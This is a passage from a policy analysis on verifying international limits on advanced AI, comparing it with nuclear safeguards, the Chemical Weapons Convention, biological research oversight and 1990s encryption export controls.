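Emery‑Xu and colleagues discuss another way to reduce intrusive inspection: letting a single international body control the most advanced AI. The body might control the supply of advanced chips and keep its training methods secret. Other organisations could still write code and analyse data, but they could not build the most powerful systems without the body's help. Inspectors would mainly have to check whether anyone else had enough chips to compete, rather than whether each country's training runs were permitted.

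Major powers might accept this more readily than inspectors in their own AI projects. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting strict, verified limits on a powerful military technology they had no substitute for. If the body were far enough ahead, rivals might also see little point in starting a secret project.

The body would concentrate enormous power. Countries would give up control of a technology that might decide their security, and one state or a group of states could take over the body and exclude everyone else. Poorer countries would have particular reason to distrust it. A similar American proposal for nuclear energy failed in 1946. As a safeguard, the body might need digital keys from several major powers to start a training run. It could also put its data centres where any of those powers could destroy them, which would be crude but would not depend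 on trusting the software.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose this option. They consider it more feasible for a few leading powers to keep the technology and stop it from spreading, as the nuclear powers have tried to do. A monopoly would still need to find undeclared chips. Emery‑Xu and colleagues concede that some form of global verification would be necessary anyway if even modest AI systems could help small groups make biological weapons.

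## The record of monitoring in other dangerous fields

Governments have tried to control dangerous science since the 1940s, and both sides of the AI debate cite the results. Supporters of monitoring usually point to nuclear inspections, while opponents point to the American attempt to restrict encryption. The record on chemical and biological weapons doesn't clearly support either side, but biology may be the most useful comparison because, like AI, it involves dangerous research that needs little equipment.

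### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. Operators keep accounts of their material, and inspectors compare the accounts with measurements, seals and camera recordings.

The main threshold is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's glossary defines as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, which needs much more processing.

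Smaller amounts are also subject to restrictions. The figure sets how much missing material inspectors must be able to detect, whether it disappears all at once or gradually. How soon they must detect it depends on how quickly a country could turn it into bomb parts. The agency allows 7–10 days for plutonium metal but 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium.

Even material that inspectors can weigh is hard to track precisely in bulk. If a plant separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors could account for it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten times the 8 kg threshold for a "significant quantity". Some experts think this threshold is too high. A critique from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats a proposal to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

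The system's worst failure was in Iraq and had little to do with the threshold. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year but saw only the declared facilities, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes what they found after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council ordered much wider inspections.

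The first inspection team noticed that Tarmiya, a site that supposedly made transformers, had an electricity supply far too large for that purpose. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium by a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s, once it had a better one. Veterans of the American programme helped to interpret photographs of the Tarmiya buildings. Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment had gone. When the team arrived unannounced at another camp, guards stopped them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

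Iraq then admitted to several enrichment projects and almost 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, nearly forty significant quantities. The inspectors succeeded because they had good intelligence and could search almost anywhere in a defeated country. Neither the United States nor China would give a foreign inspector that freedom.

Monitoring showed a different weakness in North Korea, where inspectors detected a violation but could not stop it. In 1992 the agency's samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused the further access the inspectors asked for and later built a bomb.

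PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from an American national laboratory, traces the next reform to events in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. According to SIPRI (2023), South Africa secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons before declaring in 1993 that it had built them. Inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with old production records. No similar check could show that a country had deleted every copy of an AI model.

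The reform was the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997). Countries that adopt it must describe every building on a nuclear site and report the location and general nature of government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material. They must also make every reasonable effort to report private research on a few sensitive subjects, such as enrichment. Inspectors can normally visit at 24 hours' notice and take samples of dust, soil or water, which may contain traces of secret work. The host country can arrange the visit so that it doesn't reveal commercial or weapons secrets.

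The protocol stops well short of general surveillance of scientists. Inspectors may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a country declares, and the definition of reportable research excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". MIRI's draft treaty would therefore monitor a kind of research that even the stricter nuclear rules do not require countries to report. The nuclear agency does read published papers for clues, a practice that Scher thinks an AI authority could copy.

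The protocol has allowed the agency to conclude much more about some countries. In 2024, 137 states had both the protocol and a full inspection agreement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Inspectors check only selected facilities in the five officially recognised nuclear-weapon states, according to NEI Magazine. The countries with the most advanced programmes, including the United States and China, therefore accept the least inspection.

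Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", whose original version suspends most reporting and inspection. Because of these lighter rules, the agency could draw no conclusion for 15 states in 2024. Exempting small holders saves work but also removes the means of checking that their holdings are still small.

Inspectors can quickly lose track of nuclear material when their access ends, as happened in Iran. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains enough uranium-235 for more than ten significant quantities (*Arab News' UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites (2026)*). A year later, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and Iran had not told them what had happened to the material, according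 to Al-Monitor (2026).

### Chemical weapons

Chemical inspectors have to monitor a huge civilian industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by sorting chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Each has its own thresholds, mostly measured per site per year:

| Group | Example | Declaration required | Routine inspection |
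|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | From 100 g for medical or other research; any amount for research on protection against weapons | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Above 1 tonne; less for the most toxic | Above 10 tonnes; less for the most toxic |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
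| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Above 200 tonnes; 30 tonnes for some | Above 200 tonnes |

The convention forbids making any toxic chemical as a weapon, in any amount and whether or not it is on a schedule. The tonnage thresholds only determine which sites must file declarations and accept routine inspections. This use of thresholds is much closer to Heim and Koessler's advice on crude thresholds than MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is.

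By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is probably the greatest success of any of the regimes discussed here, but it covers only weapons that members had admitted to having. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, yet international investigators later found that its forces had used both sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is so common in industry that it is not on any schedule. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that members did not add to the schedules until the following year. The victims provided the clearest evidence of a violation in both countries.

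A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. MIRI's draft would instead require the council's consent beforehand. But as Scher notes, no country has ever demanded a challenge inspection. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited the convention's inspectors to test samples on its own soil and did not demand an inspection in Russia.

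Governments may worry that a search that finds nothing will seem to clear a guilty country, or that their rival will demand one in return. Perhaps the threat of a search alone has deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell. An AI treaty should not rely heavily on a power that governments have been unwilling to use for almost thirty years.

### Dangerous biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

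The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main sponsors and soon began to break it. It built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and hid it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. His defection supports Scher's view that whistleblowers are among the best ways to find a secret project, but it also shows that a government may have to wait many years for one.

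Countries later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Quantity thresholds also suit biology poorly, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days and a vaccine factory can use much the same equipment as a weapons plant.

National oversight has therefore concentrated on the kind of experiment. In 2011 two research teams modified a bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. The American government responded in 2012 with a policy for federally funded work that covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins. A list like this is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover agents or experiments that nobody has thought to add.

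A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline, and Reason (2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, as seeing no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, says its main change was to move from a limited list of pathogens to a test based on the research's possible consequences.

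*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of them, if serious harm to society could follow. Work that only might produce such an outcome can be funded after an independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. An earlier suspension of funding for this second group continues until agencies issue their guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the reviews.

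Researchers assess their own proposals and certify the result in writing, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of those reported to pose no danger. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly enters the banned category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy applies through federal funding, so it doesn't cover most privately funded research, although universities that receive federal funds must report risky work paid for by others. An AI rule built the same way might reach the five university researchers with eight chips if they had a federal grant, but it would miss most of what happens inside the leading AI companies. The biology policy also leaves purely computational research largely unrestricted, even if it involves designing new organisms.

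It is too early to judge the new policy. Nobody knows how many accidents even the older rules prevented or how much useful research they discouraged.

### Encryption

Secrecy had failed to contain an important idea in cryptography even before the American export controls became controversial. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a practical form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it.

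The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export laws. In the early 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export some software with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the rules used key length as a threshold, much as AI laws use training compute.

The US 40-bit limit on exported encryption went out of date quickly. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France took eight days to find one using ordinary workstations. The US government later allowed 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that took 56 hours to find a 56-bit key.

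Determined people could also get around the controls. Phil Zimmermann, whose criminal investigation Kapoor and Narayanan describe, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The rules did not apply to printed books, so his supporters printed the source code in a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it to rebuild the program.

Officials also tried building access into hardware. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, encrypted phone calls but let investigators with legal authority recover the key. Two government agencies each held half of the information needed to do so, a safeguard similar to the shared control that some researchers propose for AI chips. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to get around the access system. The chip also attracted few customers.

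By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. American companies were losing sales, online shopping needed strong encryption, and a court had ruled against the government in the Bernstein case. In January 2000 the government lifted most limits on exporting ordinary commercial encryption products.

The controls probably helped the intelligence agencies by slowing the spread of strong encryption in popular software and keeping some foreign messages readable for longer. But they also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

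### How far the comparisons apply to AI

| Field | Main trigger | How a major violation came to light | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Quantity of material | Intelligence and unusually free searches in Iraq | Advanced chips |
| Chemical | Type and tonnage of chemical | Attacks in Syria and Britain | Data centres with many lawful users |
| Biological | Type of agent and experiment | A Soviet defector | Experiments on training methods |
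| Encryption | Export and key length | Authors often published openly | Algorithms and code |

The nuclear comparison is strongest for chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Belfield points out that their supply is even more concentrated. Each sensitive nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He also notes that nuclear inspections began in the late 1950s with small reactors and expanded over decades, so an AI agency would not need full powers at first.

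Supporters of comprehensive monitoring overextend this analogy when they apply it to research. Apart from improvements in bomb design, eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, whereas a fixed amount of compute becomes more useful every year. Critics think the IAEA's figures are wrong by a factor of about eight after half a century, but if AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, a compute threshold will be wrong by that much in less than two years. A thief can also copy a model and leave the original in place, so there is no missing material for an inspector to notice.

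The encryption comparison is a good warning against trying to keep an algorithm secret, because other people may rediscover it and anyone who has it can send it around the world. But opponents of AI monitoring overlook that PGP needed only a home computer, whereas a better training method may be of little use at the frontier without thousands of chips. Controls on hardware could therefore work even if controls on ideas fail, though they will become less effective if training needs fewer chips.

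Encryption was also mainly a protective technology. The government lost some ability to spy when it relaxed the rules, but businesses and ordinary people became safer. This experience shows that knowledge is hard to contain, but not that releasing a method for building superintelligence would be safe.

Biology is the closest match for small AI experiments, because the danger in both depends more on what researchers do than on how much equipment they have. The American rules suggest that a democracy can oversee such work through written declarations, expert review and occasional audits, without monitoring everyone's computer. The rules work best when scientists can recognise a dangerous result. A virologist trying to make a virus spread more easily knows what the experiment might produce, but the five AI researchers could not tell from experiments on eight chips how much their method would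 save at the frontier. Under a rule modelled on the biology policy, they could honestly certify their project as harmless and publish it before anyone realised it should have been stopped.
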